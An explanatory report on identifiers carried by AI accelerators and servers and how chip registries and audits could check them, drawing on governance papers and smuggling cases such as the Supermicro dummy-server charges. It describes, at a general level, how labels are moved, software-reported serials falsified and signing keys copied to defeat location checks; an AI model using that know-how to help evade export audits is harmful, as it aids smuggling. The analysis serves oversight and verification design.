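# Unique identifiers on AI accelerators and servers, and how easily they are spoofed

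## What a chip record needs from an identifier

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Companies mount them on circuit boards and install the boards in data-centre servers. Nearly every part carries an identifier: a serial number on a label, a number stored in a small memory chip, a number burned into the silicon or, on recent models, a cryptographic key. Manufacturers added most of these for purposes such as handling warranty claims, tracking stock and tracing bad production batches.

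Governments and researchers now want to use the same identifiers for policing. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. One proposed remedy is a chip registry, which would list individual chips with their owners and locations. Someone inspecting a machine would then have to decide whether the chip inside is the one in the record. That decision depends on the identifier, but the companies that designed warranty labels did not plan for owners who lie.

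### The layers of hardware

"Chip" in policy writing can mean any of several objects, one inside the next, and different companies number them.

| Layer | What it is | Who numbers it |
|---|---|---|
| Die | The single piece of silicon that does the computing | The chip designer sets the scheme; the factory writes the number into fuses, bits that it can set once and nobody can reset |
| Package | One or more dies, joined to memory and sealed as one component | The designer or its assembly contractor, often with a marking that gives only a part and a production batch |
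| Module or board | A circuit board with one or more packages and their power parts | The company that sells the module: Nvidia for its data-centre modules, separate card makers for many consumer graphics cards |
| Server | A chassis with modules, main processors, memory and networking | The server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, which often numbers the chassis and the main board separately |
| Rack | A cabinet of servers with shared power and network equipment | The company that assembles it, and often the data-centre operator with its own asset tag |

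An H100 server accumulates several identifying numbers as it is made, and no common scheme links them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the die to Nvidia's design, Nvidia sells the module, and a third company builds eight modules into a server and puts its own serial number on the outside. It is also not always obvious what counts as one chip, since Nvidia's later Blackwell GPUs join two computing dies in a single package.

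Operators also move parts for legitimate reasons. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that accelerators in large clusters fail often enough that operators need to swap units periodically. A registry that lists only servers will therefore become inaccurate even if nobody cheats.

### Four questions that run together

Suppose a registry entry gives a module's serial number, its owner and a data centre in Malaysia, and an inspector there finds that serial number on a module. The inspector can look up in the registry which unit the number refers to, but the label cannot prove that the module is that unit, because anyone who has seen the genuine label can print a copy.

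A chip record needs to show what the module is installed in. An owner may declare a cluster of a certain size, and a genuine module in an undeclared server makes that declaration false even if the module's own entry is accurate. The record also needs to show where the module is. An inspector on site can easily check this, but a regulator checking from a distance can rely only on what the hardware transmits.

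Location verification, the remedy that has drawn the most attention from legislators, shows why a chip's identity and its location need to be treated as separate questions. In the usual design, a chip signs a message from a server at a known place, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. This locates whichever chip holds the signing key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read the key and load it onto another chip can leave that other chip in the permitted place to reply. A remote location check is therefore only as reliable as the identity check it depends on. Physical inspection confirms a chip's location but may leave its identity uncertain.

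### Keys, certificates and fresh challenges

A plain number can identify a unit, but it is not proof of a device's identity, because anyone who reads the number can repeat it. Cryptography avoids this problem with a secret that the device can use without revealing it.

The device holds a key pair, which is two long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key inside and gives the public key to anyone who asks. The device signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key but cannot work out the private key itself. A device certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine device. To check a device, the verifier asks it to sign a new random number, called a fresh challenge. A signature recorded during an earlier check will not match the new number. Engineers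 call this exchange attestation when the signed answer also reports the state of the device's firmware.

The number on the front of a payment card is like a serial number, because a thief with a photograph of it can put it on another piece of plastic. Many cards also have a chip that holds a private key and a certificate that traces back to the bank. At the till, the terminal sends a random number, the card signs it, and the terminal checks the signature. A thief who has only the photograph can't produce that signature. But the signature shows only that a genuine card signed, not who is holding it. Accelerators have the same gap: a valid signature shows that the key is somewhere at the other end of the connection, but not that it is in the box in front of the inspector.

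### Five tests for an identifier

Uniqueness means that no two units share a value. A serial number is normally unique only within one maker's numbering, so a registry has to store the maker and the part number with it. Permanence means that the value survives reboots, firmware updates, repairs and resale, and that the holder cannot change it.

A permanent identifier is not necessarily hard to copy. Nobody can reset a fuse, so a number stored in a die's fuses is about as permanent as identifiers get. But anyone who has read the number may be able to make another machine's software report it. A private key that never leaves its chip avoids this problem because the verifier sees only signatures.

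An identifier is bound to the silicon if it stays with the die when parts are moved or replaced. A label stays with the piece of metal it is attached to, and a number in a board's memory stays with that memory chip. A regulator wants to count dies, because they do the computing, so an identifier anywhere else needs further evidence linking it to a particular die.

The last test is whether an inspector can read and check the identifier without software, databases or certificates that only the manufacturer controls. This could be the deciding test between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists untrusted designers and manufacturers among the reasons to doubt the security features inside AI chips, especially if the United States and China were verifying each other. A printed label passes this test easily but does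 badly on copying and binding. A certificate is hard to forge, but relying on it means trusting the manufacturer.

### Four levels of forger

Forgers differ in how deep into the machine they can reach, so an identifier that stops one may not slow another. Four levels of access cover most cases.

Someone with no technical training can move or reprint any external label if they have a short time alone with the equipment. The usual traces are damaged adhesive, poor printing, and a number on the label that no longer matches the one stored inside.

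Someone who controls the server's software, typically its administrator, can alter what the machine reports about itself. This may include reports from the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that monitors the server's parts even when the main processor is off. Once the method works, repeating it across thousands of machines takes little effort. It doesn't change the hardware, so an inspector who moves the module to a trusted machine should get the true number.

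A board-repair workshop has the soldering equipment and technicians to replace components, including the memory chips that store serial numbers, or to move a chip package from one board to another. This kind of work already happens at scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Reheated solder or mismatched part numbers can reveal such work.

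A hardware-security laboratory can attack the chip itself and the keys stored in it. It can image a chip's circuits with a scanning electron microscope and cut or add material on a finished die with a focused ion beam. Both tools are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues. It can also try to infer a key from side effects of the computation, such as power draw. Some attackers may not need a laboratory, though. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component designed to protect keys, despite its high security certification. Once a laboratory has found a flaw, someone may then write a program that lets an ordinary administrator exploit it.

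An attacker's willingness to be caught matters as much as their skill. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who do not care whether they are discovered. Tamper-evident seals reveal an attack without preventing it, so they deter people who expect another inspection. They do not deter smugglers whose chips have already crossed the border, because those smugglers expect no further inspection.

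### What registry proposals assume

Most registry proposals assume that a good identifier is available. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a treaty that would require cutting-edge AI chips to have unique identifiers and states to declare each chip's identifier, specifications and location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for every chip above a computing threshold, citing as a precedent the American law that traces prescription drugs package by package. Drugs are a somewhat easier case, because a pharmacy wants the genuine product, while the holder of a smuggled chip wants the record to be wrong.

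*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests adding a physical identifier to each chip during production, but leaves open how to do this cheaply without harming the chip. It treats the difficulty of chipmaking as some protection, since hardly anyone could build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. That helps against counterfeits made from scratch, but not against a real chip that carries another real chip's number, which is much easier to create.

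*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists hard-to-spoof chip IDs as an unsolved problem. Its candidates are a mark engraved while the factory processes the silicon wafer, and a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns random manufacturing variation into a fingerprint. The paper leaves open how secure these methods are and whether they would reduce performance.

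Later proposals have added more detail to the ledger than to the identifier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines a central database of serial numbers and transfers with a cryptographic identifier for each chip, "either embedded in hardware or linked to firmware". An attacker might need only control of the software to attack an identifier in firmware, but could need a laboratory to attack one in the silicon. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would hold the last recorded owner responsible when a chip goes missing. This gives owners a strong incentive to keep track of their chips, but a duplicated number could lead to the wrong company being blamed.

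*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting of nuclear material and mentions a proposal to put chip serial numbers on a blockchain. A blockchain makes old entries hard to rewrite, but it can't show whether a physical chip matches its entry. The nuclear comparison is weak here too, because inspectors can measure uranium, whereas AI chips lack notable physical attributes and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

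The most encouraging estimate comes from the same report. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a registry of chip owners and locations as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that it would take less than one year to design and implement. They assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Their registry would require owners to tell a regulator what chips they hold and where, and to update the entry after a sale, but it does not specify an identifier for the chips.

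Scher and Thiergart list chip identity verification separately, at one to three years. They suggest using a private key or a PUF for it, and warn that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust". So the figure of under a year is best read as the time to set up the ledger with whatever numbers the hardware already has. The opponents they have in mind are states that might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and against such states the ledger would depend heavily on inspectors and cameras, which the low-tech plan includes.

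O'Gara and colleagues come closer to naming an identifier for the registry. They would store each chip's public key in it, so that a verifier can check signed answers against an ownership record. They also prefer that the chip generate its own key pair, because a key created elsewhere and copied in may leave a copy behind. Baker and colleagues treat a registry as one possible way to report ownership, and they consider declaring individual chips helpful but "not strictly necessary". To trace chips from factory to destruction, they want inspections, perhaps with cameras and "hard-to-spoof, unique IDs", but they don't specify a kind of ID.

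Baker and colleagues also explain why the keys in current accelerators might not be adequate. Leading AI chips lack a region devoted solely to security, outside experts rarely get to attack the designs before release, and manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A registry that uses random audits may not need an unforgeable identifier, but the audits depend on inspectors being able to recognise false ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that a data centre able to train a frontier model needs a great many chips, so random audits would probably expose diversion without a check of every unit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise relies on random visits to confirm that the registered owner still controls a chip.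 If 5% of the declared chips have been replaced by stand-ins with false identifiers, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one stand-in is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the inspector can recognise only one stand-in in five, the chance of catching any drops to about 45%, and if the false identifiers are perfect, it is zero for a sample of any size.

Chips already in use are harder to cover because manufacturing rules cannot reach them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are millions of these chips and know of no central system tracking them. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges states to find existing stockpiles and require location mechanisms in new chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that evasion could become easier as training across mixed hardware improves, because an evader could add older unregistered chips to registered ones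 and pass a legal threshold undetected. A registry has to rely on the identifiers these older chips had when they left the factory.

American legislation may end up in the same position. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), as introduced, would have required location verification on covered chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which also counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as a security mechanism. In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. An auditor taking an inventory compares the numbers on a list with those on the equipment, starting with the labels.

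## Serial numbers printed on boards, servers and racks

An auditor can typically read some of an AI server's serial numbers from the aisle, but a technician has to switch the machine off and open it to reveal the others. The details vary by maker.

| Where the number is | Who puts it there | What an inspector has to do to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping carton | The server maker | Look at the box, which may hold something else |
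| Rack plate or sticker | The company that assembles the rack | Get into the room |
| Chassis label | The server maker | Get to the rack, and often slide the server out |
| Module or board label | The company that sells the module | Shut the server down and open it |
| Marking on the chip package | The chip designer or its assembly contractor | Remove the heatsink |

Serial numbers are a little easier to read on plug-in cards than on the modules in large AI servers. A card's label is usually on the back of the board, and some makers repeat the number on the metal bracket, which faces out of the rear of the server.

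Serial numbers on the carton and the frame can be read in seconds. Reading the ones closest to the chips requires a shutdown, which the operator of a busy cluster will resist. An auditor who is short of time will probably settle for chassis numbers, which can be used to count servers but not chips.

Most labels carry a part number, which identifies the model and is the same on every unit of it, and a serial number, which identifies one unit. A barcode usually repeats both numbers so that the label can be read faster, but it doesn't make the label harder to copy.

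The information a stranger can get from a serial number depends on the maker. Server makers commonly run web pages where an owner can enter the number to check the warranty. Dell gives each server a short code called a service tag, and its support site shows the model and warranty status to anyone who enters one. The buyer's name is not public. The maker knows which company it sold to, often a distributor, and the distributor knows the next buyer, but none of these companies necessarily knows where the machine is now.

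A warranty page can also help forgers check whether an invented number belongs to the right model. A number copied from a genuine label will pass any look-up.

Warranty service could in principle expose diverted machines, for example when a customer in Shanghai requests a repair to a server that the maker sold to Malaysia. But Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not service such machines (*Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, 2026). This policy makes smuggled hardware less attractive, and it also means that the people who buy it have no reason to give Nvidia the serial number.

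### Ink, stickers and engraving

How long a serial number stays legible and how easily someone can remove it depend on the material. Ink on a circuit board or a metal part can fade or wear away, especially near components that run hot. Reports in September 2026 described faded serial numbers on the RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

When a printed serial number fades, the same number is normally still on the retail box, on the seller's invoice and in the card's memory, where software can read it. Those copies are usually enough for an honest owner who wants a repair. They are less useful to an inspector, because the owner supplies the box and invoice, and the number in memory is read through the owner's machine. Wear and deliberate removal can also look alike.

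Stickers are cheap, and a server maker can print them at the end of the assembly line. Heat softens the adhesive, so a patient person can lift a label whole and put it somewhere else. Some labels tear or leave a pattern behind when lifted, which makes them harder to move. These features don't help against a newly printed replacement unless the inspector knows exactly what the original looked like.

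Engraved serial numbers last longest, since nobody can peel them off and grinding them away tends to leave a hollow or a bright patch in the metal. But anyone with a marking laser can engrave the same number on another piece of metal, so engraving protects much better against removing a number from a genuine machine than against copying it onto a fake one.

The kind of tampering an inspector should worry about depends on what the holder wants. A thief wants to remove the serial number, while someone who has sold controlled servers to China and must still show them to an auditor in Malaysia wants to copy the number onto another object.

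### The Shanghai rack

A November 2026 case illustrates how much people can learn from a printed number when the person who wrote it down wanted it to be right.

Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at a large data-centre project in Shanghai, borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million by Business Today's conversion) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, with computer hardware as collateral. Documents sent to Chinese regulators that month included a serial number, which Bloomberg reporters entered into a public warranty database. The database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers and racks, and the model name matched Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72.

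Nvidia designed the GB300 NVL72 rack to work as a single machine, with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace processors. It can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shipping them to China requires an American licence.

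Bloomberg then gave the serial number to Gigabyte and asked who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. The story came out on Friday 27 November. By the following Monday, Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, had said that the company traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not identify the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

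Gigabyte already had the sales record, and it needed a few days at most to look up the first buyer. The company said that no American official or Taiwanese prosecutor had contacted it about the matter. It had also asked its customers for written promises not to divert servers, and it believed that it had sent the same Malaysian customer more small shipments afterwards. A registry of transfers would have given an official the customer's name directly, without relying on a newspaper report or a falling share price to prompt the seller.

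#### What the number proves

The warranty record and Gigabyte's statement together show that the number belongs to a real rack that Gigabyte sold to a company in Malaysia. The filing shows that someone connected with a loan in Shanghai knew the number by November 2026.

A rack's serial number does not show where the rack is. The number would also be on the invoice and the packing list, and very likely in photographs a broker sent to potential buyers. A borrower might pledge a machine it had only been offered, or one it had already sold, and a bank officer who checked the collateral only on paper would have no way of noticing.

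Even so, there are decent reasons to think the rack is in Shanghai. A borrower normally wants its lender to be able to find the collateral, and listing false collateral could expose it to a fraud claim. Gigabyte reacted as if the report were true and said the equipment should not have ended up there.

Other records also suggest that restricted hardware had reached the site. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server there with Blackwell chips when it obtained a 90 million yuan loan in late 2025. Customs data from May 2025 list an $11 million consignment of roughly 42 units flown from Malaysia to Shanghai for Kezhan. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", but under the customs code for computing servers. The unit price of $264,108 was far too high for a storage chassis and about right for a server with Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs.

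That consignment left Malaysia months before Gigabyte shipped its rack, so it can only show that the route was in use. To confirm where the GB300 rack is, someone would have to inspect it in person. Even then, the plate would identify only the frame. Technicians can slide the computing trays out of an NVL72 rack, so a plate with the right number doesn't guarantee that the rack still holds its original 72 GPUs.

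Reporters had much less to work with when records lacked serial numbers. Kezhan also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips, whose model names began with a Gigabyte prefix. Its documents left out the serial numbers, and Bloomberg found these servers harder to trace. In March 2026, Reuters reported from procurement records that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips. Asia Times reported that it remained unclear how the universities had obtained them.

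Loan filings are therefore a useful place to look for serial numbers. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in Chinese central-bank records of financing by companies linked to the same businesswoman, Alice Huang, much of it listed at the same data centre. This method may stop working, though, because borrowers who have read the coverage have a good reason to leave out serial numbers if their lenders allow it.

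### Copied labels and dummy servers

Unlike a borrower who can show the collateral, the owner of a diverted server no longer has the machine and needs records that list it as still there.

In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and check that those customers still had the servers they had bought, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI servers used in Singapore allegedly using banned AI GPUs*. Reports from the same period described two ways around such audits. Some customers reportedly copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attached the copies to other machines. Others reportedly changed the number in the server's software, which requires a different kind of access and defeats a different check. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, so they are evidence that the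 methods were in use but don't show how common they were.

A duplicated serial number is hard to notice from inside one warehouse. An auditor in Malaysia sees the number once, on a machine at the location listed in the paperwork. The genuine machine has the same number but is in China, where no auditor goes. The fraud can be detected only if both sightings are recorded on the same list, for instance if a bank in Shanghai adds the number a month after the auditor did.

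#### The Supermicro charges

The best-documented case of false labels came to court in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro or name it in the indictment, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it.

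According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for the company's own use. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States. The servers then went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and on to the Southeast Asian company, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

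The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the scheme diverted massive quantities overall, but they give a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the purchases, went to China. Press reports often say "$2.5 billion smuggled", which is more than the figures in the release support.

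As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang responded by working to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the customer would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

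Prosecutors say the group placed thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines, in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025. The group used some of them again for a US Department of Commerce inspection, which the indictment dates to December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this.

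KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that, according to the indictment, one compliance auditor was away from the site, "enjoying entertainment" at the customer's expense, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the dummies. An auditor learns even less from pictures of labels than from reading them on site.

Press accounts disagree about where the stickers came from. Tom's Hardware wrote that the men moved them from genuine servers to dummies. Patel (2026) later wrote in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that they came off shipping documents. The Justice Department said only that the men removed and attached stickers on boxes and dummies. By its account, the real servers had already left for China, so the stickers must have come off them before they shipped or have come from somewhere else. The men may have been rearranging labels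 among the dummies to match the list of servers that the Commerce Department wanted to see.

If the labels came off genuine servers, each number exists only once, on the wrong object, and an investigator should look for a server with a bare patch where its label used to be, possibly in a Chinese data centre. If someone printed copies, the same number is on two objects, and the investigator should look for the second one, which could be anywhere.

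#### Why the warehouse mattered

The alleged scheme depended at least as much on the warehouse as on the stickers. When a server is running in a data centre, an inspector can check more than its label, because the server can report its parts over the network, draws power and does work for somebody. A boxed server in storage does none of these, and it has an innocent explanation, since companies do buy equipment before their buildings are ready. The false leases would have supported that explanation by showing a data centre that would supposedly need the servers.

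Tom's Hardware calls the dummies empty shells. If that is right, an inspector could have exposed any of them by opening it. Switching on a few servers that the inspector picked at random would have exposed replicas of any quality. The labels worked because nobody was expected to compare anything else with the list. According to Asia Times, the staged inventory only had to match the documents and pass routine visual checks.

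It isn't public what started the investigation, which prosecutors credited to the FBI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Prosecutors published surveillance footage and described encrypted messages about quantities, destinations and how to hide the scheme from compliance staff. Nothing in their account suggests that an auditor spotted a bad sticker. The group brought the dummies back for the Commerce Department in December, which suggests that they had worked well enough in August.

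#### Where the case stands

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts under an agreement with prosecutors. Three were the original charges of conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government. The fourth concerned obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The same article reports that the indictment accused Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the December inspection. A judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

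Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, and it describes itself as a victim. The positions of Sun and Liaw were unchanged in late November (Hindustan Times, *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*). Patel reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand-jury subpoena.

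Sun's plea settles his own guilt on those counts, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang. A plea to conspiracy also doesn't by itself establish every detail of the indictment, including exactly which label went where. It is fairly safe to accept that the dummies existed and that relabelling took place, since prosecutors have published photographs of the dummies and camera stills of people preparing them. Who at Supermicro knew, and how much of the $2.5 billion ended up in China, is still disputed or unproven.

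Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was conducting its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The ministry also said that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes.

### False markings on the chip package

People falsify the markings on chip packages as well as the labels on boards and servers. Fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with false package markings turned up in 2026. The marking gives only a model and a batch, so changing it misrepresents the kind of chip, not which unit it is. The usual victim is a buyer who pays for an expensive GPU and receives a cheaper or a dead one. Someone could also use the method in reverse, to pass off a controlled chip as a permitted one. The forger has to take off the heatsink to reach the chip, and needs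 a workshop with a marking tool to replace the marking. Traces may include a surface texture that differs from genuine parts, or a batch code that doesn't fit the model. The size and layout of the silicon are much harder to fake than the marking, and a card that powers on will usually not perform like the model it is sold as. A customs officer who only reads the marking will not detect the forgery.

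### What a label is good for

Even the least skilled of the four levels of forger can defeat a printed label, without a workshop or laboratory. The label stops only people who cannot get to the equipment or who don't expect anyone to check.

Stickers are also a small part of the cost of forging at scale. To deceive auditors about thousands of servers, the group in the Supermicro case allegedly needed replicas, boxes, a warehouse, forged leases and a cooperative auditor. The stickers were probably the cheapest item. Better stickers would have raised the group's costs slightly, whereas a rule that inspectors choose which boxes to open and which servers to switch on would have made the replicas nearly useless.

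Printed labels are still easier to use than anything inside the machine, because a person can match them to a record without special equipment or the manufacturer's help. The serial numbers also appear in places that the owner of a diverted server does not control or has not thought about, such as a bank's collateral list, a customs form or a photograph in an advertisement. The Shanghai rack was discovered this way, more than a thousand kilometres from the nearest place where anyone was supposed to have it.

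Labels also help inspectors catch false claims later. When an owner presents a server under a particular number, the inspector can keep a photograph of the label in position. If the same number appears at another site, or differs from the number stored inside the machine, the owner has to explain the contradiction for that unit. This works best if the inspector records the module numbers as well as the chassis number, because a false server then needs eight or more matching false numbers inside it, and if the photographs from every site go into one database where software can search for repeats.

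## Serial numbers and UUIDs reported by firmware and software

An inspector comparing a label with the number stored inside the machine usually has to read the stored number on a screen. The owner's software controls what that screen shows, and the number passes through several programs before it appears there.

### The numbers Nvidia's tool reports

Administrators of Nvidia hardware mostly use nvidia-smi, a command-line program that comes with the GPU driver. One command lists every GPU in the server with its serial number and its UUID, a long string of letters and digits. Reading these identifiers normally doesn't require administrator rights, though changing most GPU settings does.

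In its manual for the program, Nvidia defines the serial number as a "globally unique immutable alphanumeric value" that matches the number printed on the board. It also calls the UUID globally unique and immutable, but says that it doesn't correspond to any label.

The serial number is unique to a board, but Nvidia warns in the same manual that several GPUs on one board may share it. Nvidia recommends the UUID or the PCI bus ID to users who need consistency. The PCI bus ID is the address of a GPU's connection inside the server. It is convenient for administrators but unsuitable for a registry, because a replacement GPU in the same slot can have the same address.

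Some GPUs may not report a serial number. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user looked through output that people had posted online and found that consumer GeForce cards always showed "N/A". This is one person's observation, but it is consistent with several companies making the cards, each with its own numbering. The owner of an RTX 5090 with a faded label may need the card maker's software to find the serial number, if the card stores one.

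Nvidia's definition doesn't specify where the UUID comes from. If the driver computes it from a number in the silicon, the UUID should follow the die when a workshop moves a chip package to another board, but if it comes from the board's memory, it should stay with the old board. The manual also lists a "Per Device Identifier", a 64-bit number that Nvidia says is guaranteed to be unique to the GPU, but the entry doesn't specify where that number is stored either.

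A registry that used UUIDs instead of printed serial numbers would need someone to power up each module and record its UUID, ideally at the factory. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of genuine UUIDs, so an inspector can't tell whether an unfamiliar one is made up.

### From the screen to the memory chip

When an administrator requests a GPU's serial number with nvidia-smi, the tool calls NVML, Nvidia's monitoring library, which passes the request through the driver to the GPU. On recent models, firmware on a small processor inside the GPU handles many such requests. The serial number most likely comes from the inforom, which Nvidia describes as a small, persistent store of configuration and state data on the GPU's board.

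| Stage | Who could alter the answer | What it takes | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi or another monitoring program | Anyone with administrator rights | Basic scripting | The program file differs from Nvidia's release |
| NVML | Anyone with administrator rights | Some programming | The library file differs from Nvidia's release |
| Driver | An administrator with a skilled programmer | Knowledge of how drivers work | The driver lacks Nvidia's signature, or the BMC gives a different number |
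| GPU firmware | Nvidia, or someone who has found a flaw in the GPU's protections | A security research team | A signed report of the firmware's state, on models that support one |
| Data stored on the board | Service staff or a board-repair workshop | Service tools, or equipment to reprogram or replace a memory chip | The stored number disagrees with the label or the sales record |

The lower stages are harder to alter, but a change there falsifies the output of more software. An altered nvidia-smi misleads only the people who use that program. An altered NVML also affects other tools that rely on the library, including the Python scripts an inspector might bring. An inspector can avoid both problems by bringing clean copies of the program and the library, but these still get their data from the owner's driver.

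The GPU's firmware is much harder to replace than its driver, because Nvidia signs the firmware and the GPU is designed to reject altered versions. These checks protect the identifier only until it reaches the driver. An administrator who controls the driver can substitute a false identifier for the correct one.

Nvidia's tool can also report whether the inforom's checksum, a short number computed from the stored data, is valid. Checksums are good at revealing accidental damage but are much weaker evidence against forgery, because someone who rewrites the data can usually compute a matching checksum unless the calculation depends on a secret key.

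### Why an immutable number can still be wrong

Nvidia calls the number in the device "immutable," but an inspector sees the number that the host reports. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys eight H100 modules, sends them to China and puts older GPUs in the server. The modules in China may keep their original serial numbers and UUIDs, as Nvidia claims, while software on the Malaysian server can still display those numbers. The late-2024 reports that customers had altered serial numbers in software, if accurate, may describe a trick of this kind.

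An inspector can start the server from their own drive, with their own operating system and driver. This removes the three stages that an ordinary administrator can alter most easily. The server's own firmware still runs, though, and the owner may have altered it too. Altering firmware takes more skill, and a version that differs from the one the maker published would be suspicious.

An inspector can avoid relying on the owner's server by moving the GPU to a trusted machine. This is fairly easy with a plug-in card, but the modules in large AI servers don't fit an ordinary computer's slots. The inspector would need a compatible server, and a technician would have to shut down the original one and remove a large heatsink. An inspector could do this for a small sample but not for thousands of GPUs.

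On a trusted machine, an inspector can also read the GPU's history. Nvidia's manual describes lifetime counts of memory errors and a record of cumulative running time. If the owner says a module has been training models for two years, a very low running time suggests that the module is a recent substitute or that someone has replaced its stored data. These records are as easy to falsify as the serial number if the inspector reads them through the owner's driver.

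Cryptographic keys protect more directly against a dishonest host, which can block or pass on a GPU's signature but can't produce a new one without the private key.

### Rented GPUs

People who rent GPUs face the same problem as an inspector, and they usually can't visit the machine. Owners rent out their computers to strangers on online marketplaces, and a dishonest owner has a reason to report a gaming card as an H100 because an H100 earns more.

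Customers often get a container, an isolated environment that shares the owner's operating system. When a customer runs nvidia-smi there, the information comes from the owner's driver. Other customers get a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the owner's software creates. The owner can influence its hardware list.

A customer can check a GPU's model by running work on it. The H100 has at least 80 gigabytes of memory and the RTX 4090 has 24, so the customer can fill 80 gigabytes with random data, read it back and time the process. A server that falsely reports an H100 could keep the excess data in its main memory, but moving it back and forth would take noticeably longer. The customer can also time a large calculation as a second check.

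These tests show what kind of GPU did the work but not which unit, because any two working H100s should give similar results. They also don't help with GPUs that nobody is using. A marketplace that pays owners for keeping GPUs available, and not only for completed work, is especially exposed to invented machines, since these never have to compute anything. Its published GPU total is a count of owners' reports, and a regulator shouldn't use it as an inventory without random tests.

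### The server's own serial number

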